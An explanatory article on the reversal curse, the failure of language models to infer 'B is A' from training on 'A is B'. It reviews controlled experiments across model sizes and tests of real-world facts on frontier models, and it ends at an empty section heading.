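# The reversal curse and model scale: whether larger language models learn "B is A" from "A is B"

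## What the reversal curse is

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in large language models. A model that has learned a fact from sentences in one order often cannot produce it when a question runs in the other order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it by training models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given Barrington's name, the trained models could often supply the film. Given the film, they were no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than another name from the same training set. Two other research groups independently reported the same effect at about the same time.

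### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model in many of the first experiments, has 175 billion. The function takes in a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really do come next get higher probabilities. For a text of T tokens, as Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, set out, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

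log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each term in the sum scores one token given the text before it. In the sentence about Barrington, the title follows the name, so the sum has terms for the title given the name but none for the name given the title.

Developers first run this procedure on a very large collection of general text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of texts, which researchers can control, so it suits experiments on the curse. GPT-4 generated the fictional names and descriptions for the Barrington experiment, so the models could not have learned the facts in pretraining, and the researchers knew the order in which each name and description had appeared.

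The reversal curse affects only a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can use from its weights alone. Models easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in-context information, meaning that a user or a search tool has put it in the prompt. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, treat the two as separate problems and note that the prompt will not always contain the relevant fact.

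### The definition

A triple (A, R, B) represents a fact, where R is the relation from entity A to entity B. For example, A is Daphne Barrington, R is "directed" and B is "A Journey Through Time". *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) defines the inverse of any relation R, written R⁻¹, as the relation that holds from x to y exactly when R holds from y to x. The inverse of "directed" is "was directed by".

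Now suppose that the training texts give the fact with A before B, and that no text gives it with B before A. The forward question supplies A and asks for B ("What did Daphne Barrington direct?"). The reverse question supplies B and asks for A ("Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"). A model shows the reversal curse if it can answer forward questions and yet, on average over many such facts,

P(A | B, R⁻¹) ≤ P(A′ | B, R⁻¹)

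where A′ is a name picked at random from the same training set. Berglund and colleagues estimated both sides with ten prompts per fact that were absent from training, for 30 facts. "No higher" is therefore a statistical finding: their tests detected no difference between the correct names and the random ones.

The random name is a control against false successes, because training on any text that mentions Daphne Barrington makes her name somewhat more probable, whatever the question. One early critic reported that a fine-tuned model could reverse facts about Tom Cruise. Berglund and colleagues replied on the forum LessWrong that training on a single name might just have made the model output "Tom Cruise" more often. A random name from the same training set gets a similar boost, so if the correct name is more probable than the random one, that suggests the model has linked the film to its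 director.

Many experiments report a simpler measure, reversal accuracy, which is the share of reverse questions that the model answers correctly. Random guessing among 30 names would score about 3.3%. Low reversal accuracy is weaker evidence of total failure than a flat likelihood, because the model could have a weak association between film and director that doesn't change its first answer.

Berglund and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect that training on "A is B" would raise the probability of "B is A". People vary the order of their sentences, and a document that describes Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may well begin its next sentence with "the first woman in space". Across a large body of text, the presence of "A is B" therefore makes "B is A" more likely than a random pairing of the same names and descriptions. A model that had learned this regularity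 would raise the probability of the second sentence after training on the first, but the models did not. There is also a simpler argument from logic, since if Barrington is the director of the film, then the director of the film is Barrington. Berglund and colleagues call this a simplification, because models learn to predict what people write, which need not be what follows logically.

"Forward" means the order of the training text. The same experiments included facts with the description first, such as one about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", an invented person named Uriah Hawthorne. For those facts, the reverse question starts with the name, and the models failed on that too. Jeon and colleagues point out that the verb does not have to be "is"; the relation can be any that has a sensible inverse.

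The term is also commonly used more loosely. Lv and colleagues say only that a model handles "aRb" well but struggles with the inverse, so a gap between the two accuracies is enough to count as the reversal curse. Studies of real facts have to use this definition because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. For instance, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes the order from a Wikipedia article. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. Another page may well state the fact in the opposite order, so such a gap is harder to interpret than a controlled result.

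Berglund and colleagues define the reversal curse as the inability to infer the B-to-A direction from A-to-B examples. Adding reversed sentences to the training set therefore does not refute the curse, because the model no longer has to infer the B-to-A direction.

### Which statements can be turned around

"A is B" can be reversed by simply swapping the two sides only when "is" expresses identity, rather than membership in a class or a passing property. Dogs are mammals, for example, but not all mammals are dogs. A reader's comment on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offers the rule of thumb that "the composer of" signals identity, while "a man" signals membership. The Barrington sentences express identity because each description fits only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes of the same data.

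Symmetric relations are the simplest case after identity. If Anna is Ben's spouse, Ben is Anna's spouse, so R and R⁻¹ are the same relation and the reverse question needs no new vocabulary. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) excludes symmetric relations because its test is about which entity plays which role, and two neighboring countries play the same role. Symmetric relations are still a fair test of the reversal curse, since a model trained only on "Anna is married to" followed by "Ben" may fail to supply "Anna" when the prompt starts from Ben.

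Parenthood, by contrast, is asymmetric in the terminology of *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023), because if A is B's parent, B is not A's parent. Swapping the names without changing the word makes the statement false, and the valid reverse uses "child" instead. The inverse of "mother" is also "child", but a child has a father too, so a question that starts from the child must ask specifically for the mother. To handle this, Efeoglu and Paschke treat "mother" and "father" as narrower relations within "parent", and "wife" and "husband" as narrower relations within "spouse".

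A person has only one birthplace, but perhaps millions of people were born in the same place. If a model learns that Barrington was born in Lyon and is then asked to name someone born in Lyon, it can correctly name someone else, and a test that accepts only Barrington would wrongly mark that answer as a failure. Researchers usually exclude such facts. Lv and colleagues require a one-to-one match between names and descriptions, and Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact for which a search found more than one answer to any of its questions. The likelihood test still works for birthplaces. If the model has learned the reverse, it should give Barrington a higher probability than an equally obscure name with no connection to Lyon, even if Barrington is not its top answer.

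"Dogs are mammals" does not imply "mammals are dogs." A model that answered "What are mammals?" with "dogs" would be making an error that Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal. Asking for an example of a mammal is a different question and, like the question about Lyon, has many right answers.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that natural sentences are rarely reversible, even when they look symmetric. For example, saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness makes a different point from saying the reverse. Models learn from such sentences, so perhaps they should not treat the two orders as equivalent. A critic in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that for every reversible "A is B" there is an "A mothered B" that must not be reversed.

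The ambiguity of "is" is a good reason to doubt that a model should reverse everything it reads, but it explains the experimental result less well. If ambiguity were the cause, the probability of the right name should still rise slightly, and the tests found no rise. Berglund and colleagues also replied that even "A mothered B" should strengthen the association from B to A somewhat, because it makes sentences such as "B knows A" more likely to be true.

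### Failures that resemble it

A wrong answer to a reverse question may only mean that the model never learned the fact, so the forward question serves as a control. Calderon and colleagues add a finer control that separates encoding from recall. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in its original setting, for example by completing the source article from the point where the answer should appear. It recalls the fact if it can produce it in answer to a question without that setting, and recognizes it if it can pick the answer from a list. In their example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that links Oasis to the Boardwalk but cannot name the band when given the club has encoded the fact but failed to recall it.

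Unfamiliar wording could also explain the failure, since a model might have memorized one sentence and be unable to answer a question worded differently. Berglund and colleagues therefore used new phrasings in the forward direction as well. For example, after training on other sentences about Daphne Barrington, a model might have to continue "Ever heard of Daphne Barrington? They're the person who". When a model succeeds on these prompts but fails in reverse, order is the likely cause. On real facts, Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with natural rewordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of phrasing.

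Models can also misread relation words when the fact is in the prompt. Efeoglu and Paschke gave five fairly small open models a sentence about two entities and asked for the relation from one to the other, with the correct relation and its inverse among the options. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 25 out of 100 in one direction and 70 in the other. This shows a weakness in reading and is not evidence about how models retrieve facts from their weights.

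Chaining facts is a separate difficulty from the reversal curse, which needs only one fact. Suppose one document states that Barrington is married to Paul Reed, and another that Reed comes from Leeds. Naming the home town of Barrington's spouse takes two steps, both in the trained order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports 0% accuracy on such questions when models had learned two invented facts separately and had to answer without writing out the steps. The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of them came from pretraining. A question about the home town of the spouse of the director of "A Journey Through Time" would combine the two problems, because its first step reverses the trained order.

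### Three meanings of scale

The claim that scale does not fix the curse can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used to produce an answer, and the evidence differs for each.

When Berglund and colleagues first claimed that scale does not help with the reversal curse, they were referring to the number of parameters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters on the same invented facts, and the larger models did no better on reverse questions. A larger model can still answer more reverse questions correctly in ordinary use because it has stored more facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common. Their recall test mixes forward and reverse questions, so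 it does not isolate the curse, but it shows why accuracy has to be interpreted relative to what a model has stored.

Adding more training text in the same order did not help. Berglund and colleagues enlarged their set from a few thousand documents to 40,000, and the smallest GPT-3 model still scored zero in reverse. A broader sample of text will contain many facts in both orders, which makes the curse less visible without removing it. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. It attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for a large share of all mentions and most are rare. A rare fact may occur in only one order however much text developers collect.

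Some models write intermediate text, called thinking, before their final answer. This uses more computation but doesn't change the weights. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 9 percentage points to 2. The model might list candidate answers and check each in the forward direction, which would get around the missing reverse link without creating it. Jeon and colleagues therefore caution that such methods do not guarantee access to a fact that the weights store in only one direction.

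## Controlled tests across model sizes

In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of model sizes by fine-tuning four GPT-3 models on the same invented facts. GPT-3 was already three years old, and even its largest version is far weaker than the models of 2026. But the four models span a 500-fold range of parameters, much wider than the range in later tests on Llama models.

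### Thirty facts in each order

The researchers randomly assigned the invented people to three subsets of 30 facts each. In one subset, the name always comes before the description, as with Daphne Barrington. In another, the description comes first, as with Uriah Hawthorne. The third subset presents every fact in both orders, in separate documents.

Each name-first or description-first fact appears in 30 paraphrases that keep the original order, which makes 900 short documents per subset. The facts in both orders appear 30 times each way, adding 1,800 documents for a total of 3,600. The researchers used paraphrases because earlier work by the same group had found that varied wording helps a model use a fact in new contexts. They included the both-order facts so that a model could learn that facts in this collection appear in both orders, and could then apply that pattern to the other 60 facts.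 They used the both-order facts only for training.

The fine-tuned model received prompts with new wordings and output the most probable text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. For description-first facts, GPT-3 175B produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. The exact-match scoring partly explains the 50.0%, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

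A score of zero is below the 3.3% expected from guessing among the 30 correct names. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model would also score zero by answering with random names from the description-first facts. The model had learned in training that those names follow descriptions, but none of them is a correct answer to a question about a name-first fact.

To check whether the models failed because they could not handle the reversed question, the researchers put the statement itself in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. The 1.3-billion, 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter models scored 100% on both name-first and description-first facts. Even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, could handle the reversed question, scoring 100% on name-first facts and 96.67% on description-first facts, which is one miss in 30.

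### The probability of the right name

The published exact-match scores for the main test cover only the 175-billion-parameter model. To compare all four sizes, Berglund and colleagues applied the likelihood test from the definition of the curse to the name-first facts and averaged the log probabilities. They fine-tuned each size three times with different random seeds, for twelve runs. The table shows the averages for each size. The gap is the right name's value minus the wrong name's.

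| GPT-3 size | Right name | Random name | Average gap | Gap in each run | Lowest t-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.84 | −10.32 | −0.52 | −0.15, −0.43, −0.97 | 0.15 |
| 1.3B | −10.56 | −9.98 | −0.57 | −0.99, −0.28, −0.45 | 0.11 |
| 6.7B | −10.39 | −9.62 | −0.77 | −0.80, −0.56, −0.94 | 0.07 |
| 175B | −13.61 | −13.41 | −0.20 | −0.19, −0.70, +0.28 | 0.62 |

These are natural logarithms, so a value of −10.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 36,000. If a model had learned the reverse direction well, the right name would have a value near 0, and the gap between the right and wrong names would be around +10. But the average gap was slightly negative at every size, so the right name was typically between half and four-fifths as likely as the wrong one.

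The largest model's lower values for both names come from a single run, in which the right name averaged −19.49 and the random name −18.79. In the other two runs, its values were close to those of the small models. The gap between the two names is more informative than the values themselves, because anything that makes all names less likely lowers both values.

The gap also shows no steady trend with model size. It widens a little from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then shrinks at 175 billion. The decrease is weak evidence of improvement because it depends heavily on the one run out of twelve in which the right name came out ahead, by 0.28.

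The other eleven gaps are all negative, which is a little odd. A split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if each run were an independent coin flip, but the runs are not independent because they all use the same 30 facts. If the right names were slightly less common-sounding than the wrong ones, that would push every run's gap in the same direction. Some of the comparison names may also have come from description-first facts, which trained the model to produce those names after a description. Either would explain a small negative gap even if the model had learned nothing about who directed the film.

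### What the significance tests could detect

Berglund and colleagues ran two significance tests on each of the twelve runs. A paired t-test averages the 30 differences between the values for the right and wrong names, one per fact, and divides that average by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary across samples of facts. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average difference were zero. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of the two sets of 30 values, using the largest distance between their cumulative curves, and can detect a difference in spread even when the averages are equal.

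Neither test found a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.81 for the t-test and from 0.14 to 0.96 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the run with the lowest p-value, a 6.7-billion-parameter model gave higher probability to the wrong names than to the correct ones.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with a sample of only 30 facts. The published gaps and p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 in eleven of the runs, and about 1.6 in the unusual 175-billion-parameter run. With a standard error of 0.6, a gap would have to be at least about 1.2 to be significant in the t-test, which means the right name is more than three times as likely as the wrong one. A single run would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.7, which means the right name is five to six times as likely.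 The test would probably have missed an effect if training had made the right name only 50% more likely than the wrong one.

The three seeds only partly address this. A new seed changes the random elements of training, so three similar results make it unlikely that the failure was an accident of one run, but all three runs use the same people and descriptions. Comparisons between sizes have the same limit. The average gaps at 350 million and 175 billion parameters differ by about 0.3, well within the noise of a single run, so a slow improvement with size remains possible.

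The results do rule out a large reverse effect. In the forward direction, training raised the probability of the right answer from a tiny value to one at which the model usually gave it, a change of many units on this scale. A comparable effect in reverse would have been obvious with 30 facts, or even five. Berglund and colleagues describe their scaling plots as flat, which is fair for effects large enough to be useful in practice.

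### Attempts to help the models

To test whether a different training set-up would change the result, Berglund and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples per update. They tried 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama 7B, a model from Meta, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of them. They then used the best settings for the smallest GPT-3 at every size, without tuning them for the larger models. The largest model's forward score of 96.7% suggests that this did little to stop it from learning.

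The run with 40,000 documents used 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per fact, and reverse accuracy stayed at zero. Forward accuracy was 99.9% for description-first facts but only 9.8% for name-first facts, perhaps because the more varied phrasing made exact wording harder to reproduce. This was a single run of the 350-million-parameter model, so it does not show whether a large model would make better use of the extra text.

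The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before the prompt. They used it to train Llama 7B on 30 versions of the Barrington fact. The model then predicted held-out forward versions well. In reverse, it assigned Barrington's name no higher probability after her own description than after descriptions of other people.

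The facts stated in both orders were perhaps the most promising form of help, but 30 of them may be too few to teach a general rule. Golovneva and colleagues ran a purer version of the test with made-up codes instead of names. A typical statement was "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", and its reverse was "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". The training data contained every forward statement and half of the reverse ones, so the model could supply the missing half just by learning that each forward statement had a matching reverse. With standard training, the model scored 0% on the missing half, whether the codes were two, three or five words long. Because the model failed such a simple task, Golovneva and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

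In all of these attempts, the test facts themselves appeared in only one order. That may be decisive, since *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that a model can answer the reverse question only if training explicitly made it predict the entity the question asks for.

### Reversed instructions

The celebrity facts are all about people, so the curse might have been limited to facts of that kind. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues replaced the facts with instructions for answering questions. One training set used the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". A typical pair was the question "What was your favorite book as a child?" and the answer "Charlotte's Web". In both cases they gave the model the question and checked whether it produced the answer, so the answer-first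 instructions required a reversal.

Each training set had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the model also saw the question followed by its answer, as a demonstration of how to follow the instruction. The researchers held back the demonstrations for the other 100 pairs and used those pairs as the test. This gave the models far more help than the celebrity experiment did, because a model in the answer-first condition saw 1,000 instructions that put the answer first, each with a demonstration that put the question first.

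The researchers used models from the first Llama family with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They tuned the training settings separately for each size, then trained each model five times, for 20 passes through the data. All three sizes answered more than 80% of the held-out questions correctly with question-first instructions, but less than 7% with answer-first instructions.

Seven percent is more than a model would get by repeating trained answers at random. Berglund and colleagues attribute the excess to plausible guessing, since a model asked about a book can choose among answers that name books without having linked the question to its particular answer. With longer training, accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% with no upward trend. The range of sizes is only about fourfold, much narrower than for GPT-3, but tuning the models separately removes the objection that the larger ones had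 unsuitable settings.

### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is a small adjustment to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and facts learned that way might be stored less flexibly than facts learned in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on invented biographies, controlling all the training text about each person. They released their work days after Berglund and colleagues released theirs.

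Allen-Zhu and Li's main collection contains biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The name always comes before the attributes. A forward question asks for one of Anya's attributes, and a reverse question, which they call inverse search, gives some attributes and asks for the name.

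The test used ten kinds of reverse question, each combining one of five sets of clues with a request for either the first name or the full name. Some have no unique answer, because the collection allows only 67,200 different birth dates and many people share one. The easiest version gives all six attributes and asks only for the first name. With 400 possible first names, a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

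Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models to answer reverse questions. They divided the people into two equal groups and trained each model on everyone's biographies, plus reverse questions with answers for one group. They then tested it on the other group. Unfamiliarity with the task could not explain a failure, because the model had seen both biographies and reverse questions for tens of thousands of people. In one version, the questions came in a fine-tuning stage after the biographies. In another, the model trained on both together, which had worked better for forward questions.

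Accuracy was near zero in every version, even on the easiest question. The conference slides for *Physics of Language Models* list it as 0%. When Golovneva and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard training, their model recovered the full name from all six attributes in 0.0% of cases and the last name in 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 possible last names.

Richer text didn't help. Allen-Zhu and Li tried up to five differently worded biographies per person, shuffled the sentences, and replaced every pronoun with the full name. Replacing the pronouns meant that the name at the start of the fourth sentence came after three attributes, but the model could presumably copy it from the first sentence without recalling whose attributes these were.

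Models did become better at finding people from their attributes when the biography opened with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name only later. This control shows that the questions were answerable and that the models had the capacity to answer them. It is not a case of reversal, though, because the attributes now come before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, a short conference version of the work, state that models fail at inverse search regardless of training method, data or model size. Their evidence on size is narrower than this claim. Most of the experiments used a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters. The biggest networks were about 5.5 times larger, still well under a billion parameters and smaller than the second-smallest GPT-3 model in the celebrity experiment. Within that range, the failure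 held for three designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) and for datasets covering up to 5 million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that larger models were generally unnecessary because the data were clean and the training long enough. This is reasonable as far as storage goes. With five shuffled biographies per person, the small model could answer more than 96% of forward questions about people whose questions were left out of training, so it had enough capacity to store the facts. But a much larger model might develop other abilities besides storing facts, and these experiments could not test for that.

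The from-scratch tests therefore address the objection to fine-tuning only for small models, because the GPT-3 tests of larger models used fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that helps fill this gap. It estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. The method relies on approximations, and the researchers did not control the models' training data, so the study supports the controlled results but does not replace them.

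### Later size comparisons

Two groups later fine-tuned newer models on celebrity facts of the same kind. Golovneva and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had pretrained. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* covers chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The table gives the models' scores, in percent, beside those of GPT-3.

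| Model | Name first, forward | Name first, reverse | Description first, forward | Description first, reverse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 50.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 0.1 | Berglund and colleagues |
| Own model 1.4B | 77.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 2.3 | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 92.3 | 0.3 | 93.6 | 6.5 | *Delving into the Reversal Curse* |
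| Llama 2 13B chat | 95.6 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 5.7 | *Delving into the Reversal Curse* |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 80.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 2.4 | *Delving into the Reversal Curse* |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4 | 2.7 | 86.1 | 4.9 | *Delving into the Reversal Curse* |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 3.3 | 95.8 | 5.5 | *Delving into the Reversal Curse* |

Scores from different groups are not strictly comparable. Golovneva and colleagues accepted an answer if the right words appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* measures how many of the expected words appear in the response, so a wrong description can earn a few points for common words such as "the" and "of". This probably explains part of the chat models' 2% to 7% scores in the last column.

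Comparisons within each group are fairer, and they show no consistent gain from size. On name-first facts, Llama 2's reverse score rises from 0.3 at 7 billion parameters to 2.2 at 13 billion, then falls to 0.0 at 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 does slightly better than the 8-billion one, but its score of 3.3 is what a model would get by picking one of the 30 names at random. Golovneva and colleagues also tested two 1.4-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. Both scored 0.0% in reverse on name-first facts, so doubling the pretraining text did not help either.

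The 70-billion-parameter models used the same training settings as the smaller ones because computing resources were limited. This may have reduced Llama 2's forward accuracy, and it is a reason not to draw conclusions from small declines at the largest size. It less plausibly explains the reverse failure, since Llama 3 70B learned the forward direction almost perfectly with the same settings.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* also reports that models that had learned name-first facts usually chose the correct name when given a description and four options. Llama 2 scored 64.8% at 7 billion parameters, 70.3% at 13 billion and 66.1% at 70 billion, and Llama 3 scored 78.3% at 8 billion and 65.7% at 70 billion. Guessing would give 25%. The paper treats this as evidence that the models learn that A and B are equivalent but have trouble recalling the name.

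However, the options also let a model check each name in the trained order, as thinking does. When the researchers asked four of the smaller models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 82% to 97% of cases. For description-first facts, where models were not trained to recall the description from the name, results on the same multiple-choice test were close to guessing at every size. Yet those models could produce the right name without options in at least 86% of cases. Choosing the right name from a list therefore does not show that a model has learned the reverse link, and this ability did not improve steadily with size either.

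A multiple-choice test can thus give a much higher score than an open question about the same facts. This matters when comparing studies, because *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also reuses the celebrity facts but scores the right name against three wrong ones.

There is less evidence for most current model families. A search of research preprints found no controlled comparison across sizes for Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, and no controlled test in which larger models began to reverse facts. The search did not cover Google's Gemini or fine-tuned GPT-4-class models. The largest models with controlled results are therefore GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, and the two Llama models, at 70 billion.

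## Real-world facts in frontier models

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts learned in pretraining. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDB and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to name their parents. GPT-4 did so 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent in each pair, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

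### Problems with the celebrity test

The 79% is the share of 2,000 parents, two for each of 1,000 people, that GPT-4 named, while the 33% is a share of the resulting 1,573 pairs. Within those pairs, GPT-4's score for naming parents is necessarily 100%, because a pair was included only if GPT-4 had named the parent. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates the difference between the two directions. If the researchers had instead started from parents whose children GPT-4 could name, its score on the child question would have been 100%.

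The scoring was generous to GPT-4 because the researchers asked each child question ten times and counted a success if any answer was right. A chart in the same paper gives a success rate of 28%, perhaps because it averages over the tries, as it does for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also warn that a slightly different prompt could raise the score.

A bigger problem is that most parents of celebrities are obscure. A huge amount of text is about Tom Cruise, and some of it mentions his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but very little is about her. A question about who her son is therefore starts from a name the model has rarely seen, and the model might do badly on any question about her, whatever the order of the names in its training text. This makes the effects of direction and obscurity hard to separate. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the model fails because few texts put the parent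 before the celebrity, and few texts do so because the parents are obscure.

GPT-4 may also have been withholding answers. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and that training could have affected its answers about celebrities' families. To check this, the researchers ran the test on the base versions of Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. This result also weakens the objection about selection, since the pairs were selected using GPT-4, not Llama. It doesn't remove the objection, because if GPT-4 can produce a fact in one direction, web text probably usually states it in that direction, and Llama was trained on web text too.

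OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so a wrong answer about Pfeiffer's son does not prove that the text gave the fact in only one order, and a right answer would not prove that the model had reversed the fact. For this reason, Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative.

### A test that separates storage from access

Calderon and colleagues built a much larger test of real facts, called WikiProfile, and ran it on 13 models. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The models were four sizes of Google's open Gemma 3, four models from its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2.

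The test has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the opening paragraphs of 10,000 articles to find names and other details that could be the only correct answer to a question. It then wrote the questions and ran searches to remove any with more than one correct answer. Afterward, the researchers examined 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

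One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to its Wikipedia article, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The article names the band before the bassist, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. Each fact has ten tasks of this kind:

| What it measures | Tasks | What the model gets | What it must do |
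|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article up to the point where Paterson's name appears | Continue the text, or answer a question about it |
| Recall | 4 | A question alone: two wordings in each direction | Produce the answer |
| Recognition | 4 | The same four questions, each with four options | Choose the answer |

Each model attempted each task eight times, and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues chose these different thresholds because they reasoned that reproducing a fact once shows it is in the weights, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The recall rule is strict. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would be credited with knowing only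 66% of the facts.

By these measures, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

### Direct and reverse scores

Calderon and colleagues compared the two directions using only facts that a model had encoded, and counted a fact as recalled in a given direction only if the model passed both wordings. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse questions. The table gives the scores for five models, in percent. The columns with thinking add facts recalled only with thinking to those recalled without it, so they slightly overstate what a model would score with thinking alone. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

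| Model | Direct | Reverse | Gap | Direct, with thinking | Reverse, with thinking | Gap, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 5.7 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 5.8 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 9.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.3 | 64.7 | 10.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 8.5 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 7.2 |

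All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on reverse questions than on direct ones. Thinking improved scores in both directions, but GPT-5 gained more on reverse questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points), so the gap between its two scores shrank.

Including only encoded facts biases the comparison in favor of direct questions. The bassist is the answer to both the encoding tasks and the direct question, so a model that passes the tasks is likely to answer the question correctly. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and again separately for each type of answer, such as people and places. Reverse questions remained harder in both cases.

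The difference between the two scores also understates how much of the models' knowledge is one-way. The published breakdown of errors by direction implies that GPT-5, without thinking, passed only the direct questions for about 18% of all facts and only the reverse questions for about 9%. It could therefore handle roughly a quarter of the facts in only one direction, and in a third of those cases that direction was the opposite of the one in the Wikipedia article.

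A fact's rarity affected recall more than the direction of the question did. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 77.8% of those from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 52.9% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It had encoded 90.7% of all the facts in the least-viewed group. The 25-point gap in recall supports the suspicion that the parents' obscurity accounts for a good part of GPT-4's failures in the celebrity test.

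### What changes with model size

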